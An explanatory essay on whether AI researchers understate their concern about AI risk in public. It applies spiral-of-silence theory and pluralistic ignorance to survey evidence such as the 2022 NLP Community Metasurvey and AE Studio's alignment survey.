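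Most studies measure people once, so they can't show a spiral. Matthes's *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* surveyed the same people three times about unemployment, and the results supported the theory's claim about change over time. The role of the media is more doubtful. According to McGraw Hill's *Spiral of Silence Theory*, two American researchers found little support for media bias in a US presidential election and wondered whether the theory applies as well outside Germany. Noelle-Neumann replied that the media give people the words and arguments that make a view safe to voice. If she is right, the letters and magazine covers of 2023 should have made it easier for AI researchers to admit worry.

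### Pluralistic ignorance

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most members think. For example, ten people in a laboratory might read a famous scientist's warning about extinction. Seven find it plausible but hide their worry while they wait to see how the others react. Each of the seven sees nine calm faces and concludes that the others think the warning is silly, without considering that they may also be hiding their worry.

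A spiral of silence can happen even when everyone knows how common each view is, because people who really are in the minority may also keep quiet. Pluralistic ignorance requires people to misjudge what others think, so telling them what others actually think should help.

*Climate of silence* tested this with climate change. In the first of its two studies, people who knew that others were concerned about the climate were more willing to discuss it than people who had misjudged others' opinions. In the second, correcting the misjudgement made concerned participants more willing to talk. Those who kept quiet expected to seem less competent in a conversation about climate change, while fear of being disliked didn't explain their silence. This makes the parallel with AI more worrying, since scientists need a reputation for competence more than they need to be liked.

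However, people often make the opposite mistake and assume that others agree with them, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. In one of Noelle-Neumann's own surveys, from January 1971, West Germans were almost evenly split over whether to recognise East Germany. About 49% of supporters thought most people agreed with them, and 19% thought most people disagreed. Among opponents, the figures were 57% and 8%. Worried AI researchers who make this mistake will feel less alone than they are.

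### Who would go quiet in AI research

Both theories imply that people stay quiet when they believe they are outnumbered, and which AI researchers believe this depends on where they work. A computer-vision specialist who fears human extinction from AI may say nothing about it at a large mainstream conference. Someone at an AI safety organisation who has come to think the danger is tiny may be just as reluctant to tell colleagues.

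In a hypothetical field, a third of the 9,000 mainstream researchers and 90% of the 1,000 people in safety organisations are concerned at some agreed threshold. Among the mainstream researchers, 1% of those who feel outnumbered speak in public, compared with 2% of the rest. In the safety organisations, where talking about risk is part of the job, the figures are 5% and 10%.

| | Concerned speakers | Unconcerned speakers | Visible share | Actual share |
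|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 30 | 120 | 20% | 33% |
| Safety organisations | 90 | 5 | 95% | 90% |
| Whole field | 120 | 125 | 49% | 39% |

When researchers stay silent, each group looks more uniform than it is, so the two groups seem further apart. Although 3,000 mainstream researchers keep their concerns to themselves, the public still hears more concern than the field as a whole holds, because people in the safety organisations talk so much more.

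The theory allows for a "hard core", Noelle-Neumann's term for people who keep speaking even when they are in the minority. Writers who warned about AI for decades before it was respectable resemble this group. She also thought that people's expectations about future opinion matter more than the current balance, so a worried researcher who believes opinion is moving towards concern may speak while still in the minority. The remaining question is whether researchers actually misjudge one another's views.

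### What language researchers guessed about each other

The best evidence comes from a 2022 survey of natural language processing (NLP) researchers by Michael and colleagues, the NLP Community Metasurvey. Respondents gave their own views on a series of statements, then guessed what percentage of active researchers in the field would agree with each one, choosing from five ranges such as 20–40%. To average the guesses, the team treated each as the midpoint of its range.

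| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI, its benefits and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
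| NLP research will have a positive impact on the world in future | 87% | 71% |
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |

Among respondents, 36% thought a catastrophe plausible, and their average guess of that share was almost exactly right. If researchers had been underestimating their colleagues' concern, a form of pluralistic ignorance, the average guess should have been far lower.

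The guesses about AGI are less impressive than they look because someone with no idea what colleagues think will tend to guess around 50%, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, and the true figures were 57% and 58%. A member of the team explains in *Survey of NLP Researchers* that people who tested early versions pushed for wording that seemed controversial, which would favour statements that split the field. The guess about catastrophe is better evidence because the true figure was further from 50%. Even if a quarter of respondents had guessed 50% out of ignorance, the rest would have averaged about 33%, only three points too low.

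An accurate average can hide large individual errors. Michael and colleagues report that across all the questions, respondents' guesses missed by about 20 percentage points on average, and the 5% who were completely confident in their guesses did worst. These errors matter because researchers rely on their own guesses when deciding whether to speak. For example, the average would still be 37% if those who thought a catastrophe plausible guessed 25% and the others guessed 44%. The worried would then feel like a small minority, and the unworried would overestimate how many colleagues disagreed with them.

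Respondents thought nearly half of their colleagues held a view about scaling that only 17% held. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of ever-larger models didn't reflect what most researchers thought. A few prominent voices may well have misled researchers as well as the public. Respondents also underestimated their colleagues' optimism about the field by 16 points, which the team takes as a sign that pessimists may be over-represented in public debate. This second finding fits the inflation account better than the hidden-concern account, though doubts about a field's overall impact needn't involve extinction.

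The sample was small and skewed toward the United States. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the 6,323 researchers in the survey's target group. About 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's professional association, and 8% lived in Asia or the Pacific, compared with 26% of members. Respondents were guessing about the whole field, but the team could compare their guesses only with the answers of those who took part. If the other 95% were much less worried, the guess of 37% was too high.

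People also read the catastrophe statement differently. Some respondents thought "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and would have agreed with a milder statement, while others objected that AI systems don't make decisions. A commenter on *Survey of NLP Researchers* pointed out that "plausible" might mean a 1% chance to one person and "not impossible" to another. Michael and colleagues think the answers fall somewhere between sincere belief and signalling which camp a person belongs to.

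### Similar surveys since

In 2024 a technology company, AE Studio, used a similar design with about 125 researchers in AI alignment. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the researchers guessed their colleagues' views on research priorities very well, but misjudged them on several questions related to risk. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought most of their colleagues did. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives.

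The theories predict mistakes in this direction for safety organisations. An alignment researcher with a relatively relaxed view would feel outnumbered and might not share it, which would make the group sound more alarmed than it is. AE Studio used a language model to summarise the written comments, which described a small, insular community influenced by a few thought leaders. But the survey didn't measure whether anyone kept quiet, and the company recruited nearly all its respondents by posting on two forums. More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so even those who felt unusually relaxed may have been quite worried.

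Experts did better on a related subject, digital minds, meaning computer systems with experiences of their own. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts forecast how widely the public would believe such minds exist, then guessed their peers' median forecast. Those in AI research and policy guessed 53.9% when the true figure was 57.5%. The other groups also guessed too low, by four to eight points, but chance could explain each gap.

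Grace and colleagues came close to measuring the same thing in 2023, when they asked how much concerns about AI risk are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 671 people who answered, 55% said largely or almost entirely, 29% said somewhat, and 16% said not much or hardly at all.

The question was about "people's concerns" without specifying which people, and Grace and colleagues think respondents may have had the general public in mind. A researcher can also believe that others worry for bad reasons and still be worried. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the 671 were typical of them, at least 13% must have held both opinions, since 58% and 55% add up to 113%. Pluralistic ignorance can start this way, for example when two colleagues complain to each other about silly newspaper stories on killer robots and each leaves thinking that the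 other sees no danger.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task, and only 10% thought they disagreed a lot. The team could also ask respondents to guess what percentage of their colleagues give extinction at least a 10% chance, then tell a random half the true figure and ask everyone how willing they would be to raise the subject at work. If concerned respondents who had seen the figure were more willing than those who had not, as in the climate experiment, then misjudgement was keeping some of them quiet.

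### Calm in public, worried in surveys

Writers on AI risk often remark that researchers sound much calmer in public than in surveys. If nearly four in ten believe their field has at least a 10% chance of causing something like human extinction, it is strange that they mostly talk about other things. One explanation is that they all look calm because nobody wants to be the first to look alarmed.

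Some evidence suggests that researchers hold back. Qureshi, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview, describes long off-the-record conversations with researchers at leading AI companies who acknowledged the risks but were building the systems anyway. Even anonymity may not remove the discomfort. In the discussion of *existential risk from ai survey results*, a respondent to a 2020 survey of safety researchers recalled feeling uneasy about giving their real probabilities, in case these made the community seem weird, though they gave them anyway and thought the survey was anonymous. An experiment in *What Do We Fear?* suggests that people's willingness to voice a minority opinion depends partly on whether they expect a personal attack, so silence on social media is unsurprising.

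The main reply is that the survey answers don't reflect settled beliefs. A scientist who distrusts abstract arguments may never think of extinction as a possible result of his work, but still type 10 when a survey asks for a percentage, then go back to his experiments. In that case, his public calm reflects his attitude better than his survey answer does, and he isn't hiding anything. Christiano's view that most respondents haven't thought seriously about the subject supports this reply.

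The language researchers' answers are some evidence against this reply, because 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war when they didn't have to give a percentage. But agreeing that something is plausible requires no more thought than giving an estimate of 10%.

Asking the same people twice would help show whether their answers reflect settled beliefs. Suppose 380 of 1,000 researchers give extinction at least a 10% chance, and the survey team repeats the question three months later. If their beliefs are settled, most of the 380 should give at least 10% again. If people make up a number each time, only about 144 should, because 38% of any group would give at least 10% by chance. The steady median in Grace's surveys can't answer this question, because the median could stay the same even if individual answers changed completely.

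In September 2026, some researchers' public tone moved closer to the survey answers when Evan Hubinger and another Anthropic employee publicly supported parts of Jacob Coxon's resignation message. Former staff had earlier aimed most of their criticism at OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic had largely avoided it. This looks like a spiral of silence in reverse, in which one person's warning makes the next one easier.

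But that week, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI had just unveiled progress so striking that its own staff were debating how far and how fast the race could safely go. Researchers may therefore have spoken up because they had become more worried, not because they had discovered that others were worried too. Anthropic is also an unlikely place for worried people to feel outnumbered, since its chief executive warns about the same danger. Similar warnings from researchers in university departments, or at companies whose leaders dismiss the risk, would be much better evidence that researchers had been keeping quiet because they felt outnumbered.
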